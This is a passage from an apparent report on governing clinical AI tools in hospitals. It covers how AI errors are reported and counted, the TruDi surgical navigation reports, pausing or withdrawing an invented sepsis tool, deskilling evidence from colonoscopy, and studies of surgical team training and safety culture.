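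Near misses often go unrecorded, because a clinician who notices a wrong sentence deletes it. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British family doctors who used AI scribes, and 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. For a doctor with 25 consultations a day, that would be about three to eight faulty notes a day. Nobody will file that many incident reports, and about half of the doctors considered the errors minor or insignificant. A hospital could ask for a report only when the error could have changed treatment, such as a wrong dose, allergy or side of the body. For other errors, Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs-down button. It would be most useful if it also saved the draft and the software version.

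Faults that stop alerts from reaching staff are especially hard to notice. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), a Pennsylvania state agency, describes a case that did not involve AI. A nurse realised that her pager was not receiving alarms from a patient's heart monitor. She tested her colleagues' pagers and found that none of them worked, so she had another nurse watch the monitors until engineers restarted the system. The fault affected the whole hospital, but no other ward had reported it. Staff could similarly fail to notice that an AI sepsis tool had stopped raising alerts.

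Hospitals can rely less on staff to recognise AI if the incident form lists the AI tools that ran on the patient's record in the previous 24 hours. The reporter then only has to say whether one of them contributed to the event. This would produce some false leads, since most inpatients will have several tools running. A broader question may also help. MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34* describes how clinicians can earn credit in a Medicare payment programme by adding a field for "AI-attributable events" to their incident system. The definition covers any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions, so staff don't have to work out whether the software counts as AI. The resulting figures will include ordinary software faults, which a reviewer has to separate out before anyone uses the total as a measure of AI-related events.

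### What the counts show

Pennsylvania has one of the largest incident databases in the world. *Patient Safety Trends in 2024* (Kepner and Jones, 2025) analysed 315,418 reports for that year alone. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025) searched the database for events involving AI. The Patient Safety Authority, where Taylor works, says that "very few" reports described AI as a cause or contributing factor. It gives neither the exact number nor the sample size, so the study does not provide a rate.

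In most of the reports Taylor found, AI had detected a problem or was meant to prevent one. For example, it spotted findings on scans that a person had missed, or predicted that a patient was about to get out of bed, though staff sometimes arrived too late to prevent a fall. In a few cases AI contributed to the event. One new program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff reportedly took longer to find an urgent one. The balance between helpful and harmful cases may be misleading, because staff know AI was involved when it flags something they overlooked but may never learn that it missed something too. The agency warns that its data may understate how often such events occur, and asks staff to write "AI" and the product's name in their reports.

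National device reports give a firm count but little else. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports in the FDA's database to a set of 823 AI devices for the years 2010 to 2023. That is barely more than one report per device over 14 years. Two types of product, a system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. (The paper's text attributes more than 98% to fewer than five devices, but its own table puts even the four most-reported product types at 82%.)

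Babic and colleagues do not conclude that these two products are worse than others. Nobody knows how often people used each device, and some makers may report more diligently. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% did not indicate whether a health professional had made the report. The database classed two events as deaths, but neither report indicated that the device was to blame.

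In August 2026, ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are percentages of respondents rather than outputs, so they do not show how often the tools fail. The 35% who were unsure may be the most useful figure, because many of these respondents are responsible for knowing whether such errors occur.

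The VA cannot count the events, and it has no way to measure how widely staff use its chat tools for clinical work. None of these sources therefore supports a rate of harm such as "AI harms one patient in 10,000".

### Sharing reports between hospitals

One hospital may see a rare fault only once. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals share safety information so they can recognise patterns sooner. In the United States, a hospital can send confidential reports to a patient safety organisation (PSO), a federally certified body that collects and analyses reports from many hospitals. Federal law generally keeps the material a hospital prepares for a PSO out of lawsuits, though lawyers can still obtain the patient's chart. Hospitals that report to a PSO must still meet their legal duty to report serious device injuries.

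ECRI runs a patient safety organization (PSO) that has gathered more than 8 million safety reports. It also has a separate network, dating from 1972, for reporting problems with medical technology, which is free and confidential. In August 2026 it added a way to report suspected AI errors, including those that staff caught before they reached a patient. ECRI investigates, shares its findings with the person who reported the error, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if it identifies a risk. This could help a small hospital that has nobody qualified to investigate a model, although ECRI can only examine errors that someone has noticed and reported.

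Hospitals automatically send outcome data to the American College of Radiology's registry, so it does not depend on anyone suspecting a fault. Because the data include routine results, the registry can calculate how often a tool is wrong and compare one hospital with the rest. Joyce and colleagues call it an early example, limited to particular fields. Extending it to AI scribes would be harder, because someone would first have to decide whether each note was correct.

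Regulators' databases are public, but hospitals contribute little to them. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* states that health facilities file about 0.5% of device reports in the United States, while medical institutions file between 3.3% and 8.6% in Israel. These figures cover all devices, not only AI. Manufacturers file most reports, often without having seen the patient or the ward, which may explain some of the gaps that Babic and colleagues found.

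### The surgical navigation reports

In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added a machine-learning algorithm to the system. In about the three years before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, the FDA has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.

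The later reports describe at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allege that the system misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. In one case, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two other patients each had a stroke after a major artery was damaged. Both have sued, claiming that the AI contributed, but Reuters could not verify their allegations.

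Acclarent denies the claims in both lawsuits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation where something went wrong. It added that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury.

Integra is right that a single report cannot prove the cause, but its reply does not explain why reports rose to roughly eight or nine times the earlier yearly rate. If surgeons also used the system eight or nine times as often, the risk per operation may not have changed. Publicity or lawsuits could have prompted more reports, and the company may have changed other parts of the product at the same time. The two stroke cases do not show whether the software was the cause, because the same surgeon performed both operations and they may have had more in common than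 the software. By the end of 2024, he had also received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent, which any hospital investigating such a case should know.

To find out whether the AI was responsible, investigators would need the number of operations performed with each software version and a record of what the screen showed during each injury. They could then compare the displayed position with the instrument's likely true position on the patient's scans, and run the saved data through the older version. The FDA's reports don't include the number of operations, and most lack enough detail for such a test, but hospitals that use the system may have both. A hospital with TruDi could start with its own records and ask its surgeons to check the displayed position against a visible landmark more often while it investigates.

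## Pausing, repairing or withdrawing a tool

In the invented sepsis example, the tool's PPV has fallen to 17%, so the committee must review it within a week. Each month the tool now raises 28 true alerts and about 140 false ones, and misses 42 of the 70 patients with sepsis. The committee can pause the tool, repair it, restrict it to some patients, replace it or withdraw it. It must also decide whether to leave the alerts on in the meantime.

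### Who may pause a tool, and when

Pausing a tool should be easier than restarting it. The on-call lead should be able to pause a tool alone at any hour, but both of its owners should have to agree before it restarts, since they can confirm that the fault has gone. A pause also needs an end date. Without one, a tool can stay off for a year even though nobody has decided to withdraw it, or come back on because a software upgrade restored its old settings.

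Before the cause is known, the on-call lead has to judge whether the fault could harm another patient that night and whether staff would notice it. An alert on the wrong patient's record, for example, requires an immediate pause. Sometimes a partial pause is enough. In the invented AI scribe example, the tool wrote "50 units" of insulin instead of "15", so the committee stopped it from entering insulin doses but let it keep writing the rest of the notes.

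The sepsis tool's decline is less urgent. Pausing it for a week would prevent about 33 false alerts but also six or seven true ones, so the committee could reasonably leave the tool on while it investigates. The committee should tell staff the same day that the tool now misses six in ten cases, because the greatest danger is that a nurse will be reassured by the absence of an alert. In the EU, the legal duty to suspend use may eventually remove this choice.

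In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from Epic's first sepsis model. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) attributes the pause to spurious alerts caused by a change in the hospital's patients. COVID-19 can cause fever, fast breathing and abnormal blood results, which are also signs of sepsis.

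### Matching the repair to the cause

The right repair depends on what went wrong, so the technical owner should check the simplest causes first.

| What the investigation finds | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| The tool no longer receives a blood test or vital sign | Restore the data and recalculate the scores |
| Performance fell just after a software update | Return to the earlier version |
| All scores have moved up or down, but the tool still ranks patients well | Change the alert threshold |
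| The tool fails in one group of patients | Restrict its use, then consider retraining |
| Patients or treatments have changed throughout the hospital | Retrain or replace the tool |
| Staff are using the tool in ways nobody intended | Train them or redesign the workflow |
| No repair restores the agreed performance | Replace or withdraw the tool |

Changing the threshold is cheap and quick, but it can't fix the invented tool. Raising the threshold increases specificity and lowers sensitivity, and lowering it does the reverse. Here both have fallen, so the tool has become worse at telling patients with sepsis from the rest. Suppose the two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. If the committee raised the threshold to get back to 93 false alerts a month, it would get only about 22 true ones, a PPV of 19%. If it lowered the threshold to get back to 42 true alerts, it would get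 about 277 false ones, a PPV of 13%.

Restricting the tool works better if its errors are concentrated in one place. Suppose a cancer unit that opened in the spring accounts for 60 of the 140 false alerts but only four of the 28 true ones. Turning off the tool there leaves 24 true alerts and 80 false ones, which raises the PPV to 23%, above the limit. The unit then needs another way to find sepsis. The committee should also check the result against the next month's data, because in any month some ward will look worst by chance.

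Retraining takes longer. The hospital treats about 840 patients with sepsis a year, which may be enough to retrain a model, but a hospital a tenth the size would treat only about 84. Some of the records will also reflect treatment that the tool prompted. If retraining takes three months, the old version will produce another 420 false alerts and 84 true ones if left on, so the committee still has to decide whether to pause it in the meantime.

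Liao and colleagues describe how UW Health repaired tools by replacing them with better versions, including a retrained model, one that used a different algorithm and one that predicted a different outcome. A replacement needs the same local testing as any new tool, preferably in a silent run on the patients the old tool is scoring. Without this testing, the hospital may replace a tool whose weaknesses it knows with one that has undiscovered weaknesses.

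Sometimes the problem is in the processes around a tool or the way people use it, rather than in the model. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio relaunched its service desk chatbot after the opt-out failed and users got poor service. Its chief information officer, Denise Zabawski, told Becker's Hospital Review that the hospital had not put the right processes in place around the chatbot, a problem that retraining the model would not have fixed. If a clinical tool is sound but a few people misuse it, Joyce and colleagues recommend retraining those users and removing their access in serious cases.

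### What the hospital loses by withdrawing the sepsis tool

If none of these repairs works, withdrawing the tool would spare staff about 140 false alerts a month but lose 28 true ones. A true alert helps only if staff would otherwise have recognised the sepsis later, so the committee has to estimate how many of the 28 patients staff would have recognised without the alert, and how soon.

| Patients staff would have caught just as soon | Patients who lose an earlier warning | Alerts per patient who benefits | Staff time per patient who benefits |
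|---|---|---|---|
| 26 of 28 | 2 | 84 | 14 hours |
| 21 of 28 | 7 | 24 | 4 hours |
| 14 of 28 | 14 | 12 | 2 hours |

The table assumes that each alert takes ten minutes to deal with, which adds up to 28 hours a month. In the first row, nurses would probably do more good by spending those hours checking vital signs. In the last row, withdrawal would be hard to defend unless the hospital had a better replacement. It also matters how long staff would take to recognise the patients without the tool. If they would recognise all seven patients in the middle row within half an hour, the loss is small, but if they would not do so until the next morning's ward round, some of those patients could die.

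Reviewers can start with the EHR, comparing the time of each true alert with the time a doctor first ordered antibiotics or cultures, or first wrote that the patient might have an infection. If any of these came before the alert in 15 of the 28 cases, staff learned nothing new about those patients from the alert. The other 13 are harder to classify, because the alert may not have prompted an order that followed it.

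A trial would give a better answer. The hospital could hide the alerts on a randomly chosen half of its wards, while the tool kept calculating scores, and compare how quickly staff started treatment in the two halves. As a safeguard, a nurse outside the ward could watch the hidden scores and phone if nobody had acted on a high one after two hours. With about 14 true alerts a month in each half, the trial would need several months to detect anything but a large difference.

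The comparison should also include whatever replaces the tool. If nurses screen every patient against a written list, they will find some of the 28 themselves and may also find some of the 42 patients the tool now misses.

### Whether staff lose skill by relying on a tool

Records from before the tool's launch could overstate how many patients staff would now catch without it, if staff have since lost some of their ability to work unaided. The evidence on this comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

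*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen specialists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, carried out the examinations.

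The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In a comment quoted by Scimex, Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved in the study, called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

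The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, so other changes that winter could have lowered the detection rate. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without AI. The later patients in the main comparison were slightly younger, and the adjustment for age only separated those under 60 from the rest. The largest falls were at the centres that had started with the highest rates, where some decline was likely by chance alone.

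In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they had achieved before it arrived. This raises another doubt, because a change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without AI, whereas a loss of unaided skill should mainly lower it without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. Their data can't settle which explanation is right. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matters more for cancer, did not change.

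A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
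| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was withdrawn than before it was introduced. But the confidence interval allows for a fall of up to 24% in the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp. The less experienced doctors were learning throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase.

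Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so this is not simply a dispute between rival teams.

A little evidence suggests that AI can even help trainees learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better quality measures in later colonoscopies by doctors who trained with AI, but it studied only six doctors. Sánchez found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study and treats it as an early signal.

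Spotting a polyp on a screen is different from recognising sepsis in a confused patient, so none of these figures can be applied to the invented hospital. But they give its committee a reason to measure what nurses can do now instead of relying on records from before the tool was introduced. If skill returns after a tool is removed, the risk to patients will be greatest in the first weeks.

### Taking the tool out of service

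Decommissioning starts with finding everything that uses the tool. Besides the pop-up, the dashboard and the emergency response nurses' list, the sepsis score may feed another model, a monthly quality report or a research project. The technical owner can trace the electronic connections, but only ward staff can describe informal uses, such as a charge nurse using the scores to decide which patients to put near the nursing station.

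The fallback should start before the alerts stop. If nurses will screen patients against a written list, they should do so for a week or two while the tool is still running. Staff can then see which patients the tool catches and the list misses, and fix the list before the tool is turned off.

The best time to switch off the tool is a weekday morning, when both owners are at work. The technical owner first hides the alerts but keeps the scores running in the background for about a month, so that the alerts can be restored quickly if something goes wrong. A fault in the scores, such as mixing up patients' results, is a reason not to restore the alerts. After that month, the technical owner stops the model and removes its scores from every screen, because showing a score that no longer updates is worse than showing none.

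When a hospital pauses or withdraws a tool, staff on every shift need to know the date, the reason and what to do instead, including night staff and agency nurses who may not read a general email. A note where the alert used to appear will reach people who missed the announcement. Staff who reported problems with the tool should hear that their reports contributed to the decision.

Patients usually don't need to know that a hospital has changed its sepsis alerts, but they should be told if a fault may have affected their own care, as with the man who went home with the wrong insulin dose in his chart. If patients used the tool directly, the hospital should tell them where to go instead, including anyone who tries an old link or phone number.

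The hospital should export its records before it ends the contract, since the vendor may cut off the hospital's access on the last day. A lawyer may ask about a missed case years later, so the records should include the versions in use, the thresholds, past scores and alerts, staff responses and the committee's decisions. The hospital should also cancel any automatic renewal, close the vendor's access to its systems and get written confirmation that the vendor has deleted patients' data as the contract requires.

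Staff then have to watch for harm. In this case, the committee could track the share of patients with sepsis who receive antibiotics within three hours. Suppose that share falls from 80% to 70% after the hospital removes the tool. With 70 patients a month, comparing one month before with one month after has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the 10-point drop could easily be chance. Comparing three months before with three months after narrows the margin to about 8 points. Because the risk may be highest at the start, a doctor should also read the charts of patients with delayed treatment every week for the first month or two.

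After withdrawing a tool, the hospital keeps its inventory entry and adds the date and a specific reason for the removal. The next committee can use a reason such as "PPV fell to 17% and no repair restored it" to decide what to ask a vendor.

### Why hospitals have dropped AI tools

UW Health's record is unusual because its committee defined its terms before counting. Liao and colleagues report that by 2022 the committee had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one tool stopped before launch, across nine applications. It did not count tools removed for errors or poor performance as retired, and the paper gives no number for such removals.

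One of the retired tools predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers rose, the hospital raised staffing on all days, so it no longer needed the forecast. The tool that never launched had performed poorly before anyone used it in patient care.

The Baptist Health South Florida navigator that over-referred patients to urgent and emergency care had fewer than 100 users a month, Becker's Hospital Review reports. City of Hope stopped using a commercial AI tool for improving clinical documentation because of security and privacy concerns, and built its own. Mahaska Health in Iowa dropped several separate pilots that had not proved useful in clinical work or that Epic was likely to duplicate.

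Two more cases come from late 2026. Nebraska Medicine ended a pilot of a tool for its cancer registry, a database of patients' diagnoses and treatment, after accuracy levelled off near 80% (Bruce, 2026, *The pilot we killed*). If that means one entry in five was wrong, staff would have had to check every entry to find the errors, using up much of the time saved. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) lists the AI fall cameras at Renown, a Nevada health system, among tools that patients ignored or Epic made redundant.

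| Organisation and tool | Stage | Reported reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| UW Health: forecast of busy emergency days | In use | No longer needed |
| UW Health: unnamed tool | Before launch | Poor performance |
| Baptist Health South Florida: patient navigator | In use | Unsuitable advice and few users |
| City of Hope: documentation tool | In use | Security and privacy |
| Renown: fall cameras | Bought | Patients ignored it or Epic duplicated it |
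| Nebraska Medicine: cancer registry tool | Pilot | Accuracy near 80% |
| Mahaska Health: separate pilots | Pilot | Unproven, or likely to duplicate Epic |
| FMOL Health: billing tool | Before launch | Much harder to introduce than promised |
| MUSC Health: insurance denials tool | Before launch | Epic released its own version sooner |

None of these nine accounts gives harm to a patient as the reason. Poor results played a part in three, but of those tools only Baptist Health's navigator was already advising patients. Low use or duplication played a part in four. Several of the tools were not clinical. The University of Michigan's decision was closer to a safety decision, but it was a pause, and the reported problem was spurious alerts rather than an injury.

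These accounts do not show that AI tools seldom harm patients. Most come from technology executives speaking to a trade magazine, and they are more likely to discuss budgets and duplicate software than an injury that could lead to a lawsuit. A hospital may also withdraw a harmful tool because staff rarely use it, without discovering the harm. If nurses ignore an alert because it is usually wrong, the committee may see only that nobody uses it.

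A hospital may withdraw a tool that works because it takes too much work to maintain. Muhammad Siddiqui, chief information officer of Reid Health in Indiana, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Tech investments health systems are scrutinizing in 2026* that some of Reid Health's add-on products "did not fail" and brought limited benefits. The problem was the continuing work of supporting, connecting and governing them. This is a legitimate reason to remove a tool, since the same staff could be monitoring a more useful one. The hospital should still check whether any patients depended on it.

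### What delays withdrawal

In a Becker's Hospital Review discussion about the growing number of AI agents, Sudipto Srivastava, chief data and analytics officer at Montefiore in New York, says of health systems, "We're really good at addition, we're really bad at subtraction." *CommonSpirit CIO Daniel Barchi*, also from Becker's, reports that CommonSpirit had about 60 active AI tools in its 2023 fiscal year and about 250 in 2026. Barchi says that more tools are not necessarily better and that at some point a health system has enough.

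Sunk cost is one reason hospitals keep tools. If a hospital has spent $800,000 introducing a tool, its leaders may feel that removing it would waste the money, although keeping it won't bring the money back. Fees owed under a long contract also discourage removal, and they make a replacement harder to afford because the hospital would be paying for both tools. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?*, John Brownstein, chief innovation officer at Boston Children's Hospital, says the hospital committed to specialist vendors before testing whether the large platforms could do the same work. It now compares the two before signing a contract.

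Vendors' promises to improve their tools are harder to judge because some are kept. John Muir Health in California kept several disappointing pilots. Priti Patel, its chief medical information officer, told Becker's Hospital Review that the problems included unexpected results, poor adoption, high costs and outcomes that fell short of projections. The hospital persisted because the vendors seemed to be improving the products in response to its feedback, and because staff need time to adopt a new tool.

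This argument is reasonable. Early results partly reflect how well staff have learned to use a tool, and a hospital that withdraws it after three months may never see what it can do. Epic's second sepsis model was much better than its first, so vendors do sometimes fix serious weaknesses. A pilot also limits how many patients are exposed to a poor tool, and the hospital may learn something useful from the pilot. Patel does not claim that the pilots have succeeded.

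But the same argument could be made every year. Patel gives no figures for the improvement and no date for a decision. A hospital could write down what has to improve, by how much and by when, and agree to end the pilot if it doesn't. For the invented sepsis tool, that might mean a PPV of at least 25% with a sensitivity of at least 55% within four months. Baptist Health in Jacksonville, a separate organisation from the one in South Florida, now expects its partners to accept explicit accountability for results, which would give such a deadline some force. The case for waiting is also weaker when a tool can injure someone than when it only saves less time than expected.

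A hospital can often turn off an AI tool built into its EHR without much trouble, but replacing it is harder because a rival product needs its own contract, connection to the EHR and place in the clinicians' routine. TechTarget's *Balancing health AI management with growing vendor sprawl* reports on a 2026 survey of more than 60 technology leaders, in which 74% said that dependence on their EHR vendor's plans for AI was holding them back. The question was about waiting for new features, so the result is only indirect evidence about removing old ones.

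Barchi, however, finds built-in tools much easier to govern and to train staff on, so CommonSpirit has deliberately moved towards tools within the platforms it already uses. He may well be right about daily use, but the convenience gives a hospital less reason to look for something better when a built-in tool performs poorly. A hospital may also drop an outside tool to save money once its EHR vendor offers a similar feature, even if the outside tool is more accurate. Testing both on the same patients would guard against that.

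Removing a tool also takes staff time, which is scarce. Only 4% of the leaders in TechTarget's survey said they had enough IT staff and resources to sustain their oversight of AI vendors. Tracing a tool's connections and exporting its records compete for that time with launching new tools, which executives are usually waiting for.

If a tool has no owner, there may be nobody to propose removing it. Ryan Smith, Intermountain's chief digital and information officer, says in *AI regrets?* that operational ownership matters more to an AI project than technical sophistication. He was talking about making tools succeed, but an owner is just as necessary for withdrawing one, because somebody has to read the results, speak to the wards and bring the case for removal to the committee.

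Hospitals can make removal the default by giving each approval an expiry date. Barchi expects some of the tools CommonSpirit builds itself to need revision after 18 to 24 months, which would be a sensible approval period for many other tools. When the date comes, the owner has to show that the tool is still worth using. If nobody applies to renew the approval, the committee starts the fallback and sets a date to switch the tool off.

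## Judging whether challenge and review make patients safer

A governance committee should be able to show that its work is worth doing, just as a tool's owner must when an approval expires. Its members and the tool owners spend hours on forms, chart reviews and monthly figures, and some of them could spend those hours with patients instead.

It is easy to run together three different claims about what helps patients.

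| Claim | Comparison that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tool improves outcomes | Similar patients treated with and without the tool, preferably on randomly chosen wards | The tool's accuracy |
| Reviewing AI tools improves outcomes | Hospitals that use the same tools but review them differently, or the same hospitals before and after they start reviewing | The number of committees or completed reviews |
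| A culture of challenge improves outcomes | Wards with the same tools and the same reviews, where only some staff receive training and support in speaking up | Staff's opinions of their own culture |

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A hospital that buys only reliable tools may review them carefully for years without preventing any injuries. Staff may also speak up readily about a tool that their committee never reviews.

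The committee's monthly checks help patients only if a tool's performance declines and the committee notices before the nurses do. When the invented sepsis tool declined, it went from missing 28 patients with sepsis a month to missing 42. Suppose the checks find this five months before anyone would otherwise have noticed, and a repair restores the original performance. Over those five months, the tool then flags 70 patients it would have missed. If staff learn something new from a quarter of its true alerts, about 18 of the 70 benefit.

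### Direct evidence on AI governance

No study indexed in PubMed appears to compare hospitals, or periods, with and without AI governance on errors caught, time taken to detect a failing tool or harm to patients. Preprints or hospitals' internal evaluations may include such a comparison, but hospitals cannot yet cite one as established evidence.

El Arab and colleagues examined 25 reviews, identified through searches up to February 2026, and found little to fill the gap. One review covered 39 sources on monitoring clinical AI, of which only nine described a method tested or used in clinical practice. Three of the 39 dealt with monitoring for fairness, and one of those described its use in practice. Another review assessed 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI and found that 84% covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after launch.

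The reviews agree closely that hospitals should monitor their tools, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. El Arab and colleagues warn that many governance papers may be repeating one another because they draw on the same influential frameworks and policy documents. They also conclude that the literature cannot show which metrics, thresholds or governance models work best.

They report the strongest evidence for silent runs. A review of 75 such evaluations found that tools often did worse in a silent run than in earlier tests on old records. A hospital that skips this step may therefore switch on a tool that performs worse than expected. This evidence does not show how many patients benefited from silent runs, since the scores did not affect their care.

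Studies of clinical AI tools rarely record the data needed to judge whether staff challenge makes patients safer. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review of 11 studies, found that only two had planned in advance to monitor adverse events. Those two and one other study reported no severe events caused by the AI, but they relied mainly on patients' reports of side effects and did not actively look for harm from the software. None of the 11 reported how often clinicians agreed with the tool or overrode it. Even if a tool improved outcomes in one of these studies, we could not tell whether clinicians had contributed by rejecting its mistakes.

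*From model failure to system harm* identifies the same gap in the evidence. Researchers have documented many hazards but have rarely traced one from the model's output, through the clinician's response, to what happened to the patient.

Surveys provide little evidence about whether challenge and review make patients safer. ONC counts the hospitals that evaluate their predictive models, but this count does not show how the evaluations affect patients. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) describes a survey of just over two dozen health system leaders by KLAS Research and the Center for Connected Medicine. The survey found significant gaps in how their organisations validated AI tools and measured success, so many of these organisations may be unable to tell whether a tool helps or whether reviewing it helps.

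Hospitals' own accounts show that committees sometimes act. UW Health, for example, stopped a poor tool before launch. But without a comparison, we can't know whether frustrated clinicians would have got rid of it soon after launch anyway.

Some parts of governance hardly need a trial. If alerts are appearing on the wrong patients' records, a hospital should stop them without first testing whether this prevents harm. Evidence matters more for the routine work that takes up most of the time, such as monthly checks that usually find nothing. A hospital could use those hours for hand hygiene or an extra nurse at night instead, and there is no good estimate of which would prevent more harm.

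### Team training in surgery

Hospitals have to rely on research that did not involve AI for evidence that challenge saves lives. The best-known example comes from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the hospital system for US military veterans, which began a national training programme for surgical teams in 2006. Each hospital spent two months preparing, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another when they saw a risk, and to use checklists in briefings before each operation and debriefings after it. Trainers followed up with four coaching calls over the next year.

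*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared deaths within 30 days of surgery at 74 hospitals that had received medical team training with those at 34 that had not yet received it. The study covered 182,409 operations and adjusted for how ill the patients were.

| | Deaths per 1,000 operations at the start | Deaths per 1,000 operations at the end | Estimated fall in annual mortality |
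|---|---|---|---|
| 74 trained hospitals | 17 | 14 | 18% |
| 34 hospitals not yet trained | 15 | 14 | 7% |

Both groups finished at 14, so the trained hospitals improved more partly because they started with a higher death rate. A group that starts with an unusually high death rate will often improve by chance. Neily and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching hospitals on their earlier death rates, size, complexity and location. After matching, the decline was still about 50% greater in the trained group (95% confidence interval 10% to 107%). Deaths also fell by about 0.5 per 1,000 operations for each further quarter a hospital spent in the programme, as one would expect if the training worked.

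The order of training was not random, however. Regional directors ranked their preferred training dates by how ready their hospitals were, and a hospital that is ready early may be better managed in other ways. The programme also combined several measures, so even if it saved lives, the study cannot show how much the permission to challenge contributed. Most of the benefit might have come from the checklists alone, or from the coaching. AHRQ also identifies the support of senior leaders, who made the programme compulsory, as a possible factor.

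A randomised trial of team training did not find the same benefit. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a systematic review, describes a trial by Duclos and colleagues in which deaths fell both in the hospitals that received training and in those that did not. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval ran from a 62% relative reduction in the odds of death to a 72% increase. The review attributes this result to flawed methods, particularly inadequate blinding, but the trial's imprecision matters at least as much because it could have hidden a large benefit. Still, if the researchers had studied only the trained hospitals, they might have credited the training for the fall in deaths.

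The benefit may also fade. In another study in the same review, mortality dropped from 2.7% to 1% nine months after training, then rose to 1.5% a year later. The study had no control group, so both the fall and the later rise could have had other causes.

Results for surgical checklists, which the VHA programme included, are also mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviewed 25 studies. In one American study of 6,935 patients, wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%. Overall mortality barely changed, from 0.9% to 1%, and infections after heart surgery rose from 7.4% to 13.9%, though that rise could easily have been due to chance. A hospital that reported only the bowel surgery result would make its checklist look much more effective than the full results suggest.

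For the VHA result to carry over to AI tools, somebody on the ward has to be able to see the error. A theatre nurse can see that a surgeon is about to operate on the wrong knee, but when an AI tool fails to raise an alert, a ward nurse sees nothing to challenge. The challenge also has to reach someone who can act on it, and in surgery that person is already in the room. Finally, staff have to train together, which is easier for a surgical team than for the hundreds of people who see one AI tool's output. The result probably carries over best to small teams that use a tool together, such as the staff of a colonoscopy suite.

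### Safety culture and psychological safety

Safety culture is broader than psychological safety. It includes how managers respond to errors, how well teams work together and whether an organisation learns from its mistakes. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 34 studies that compared staff's scores on culture questionnaires with rates of harm to patients. In 76% of them, better scores were associated with fewer adverse events.

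That percentage gives a small study the same weight as a large one. One of the positive studies covered only seven hospitals and reported a nearly perfect correlation (−0.96) between teamwork across units and infections after bowel surgery. A correlation that strong is suspect when it comes from only seven hospitals. The questionnaire also has 12 parts. If a researcher tests 12 independent measures that have no connection with harm, the chance of at least one statistically significant result is about 46%.

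The larger studies have produced mixed results. A Norwegian study of 46,026 emergency admissions to 20 hospitals found more deaths within seven days where staff gave the safety climate lower scores. An American study of 57,880 surgical patients at 52 hospitals found no link between safety climate and either deaths or complications, although complications were less common where staff reported better communication with doctors. A Swiss survey of 1,630 nurses at 35 hospitals found no significant link between safety climate and any of six types of harm, including falls and drug errors. An earlier meta-analysis, from 2013, also found no significant link.

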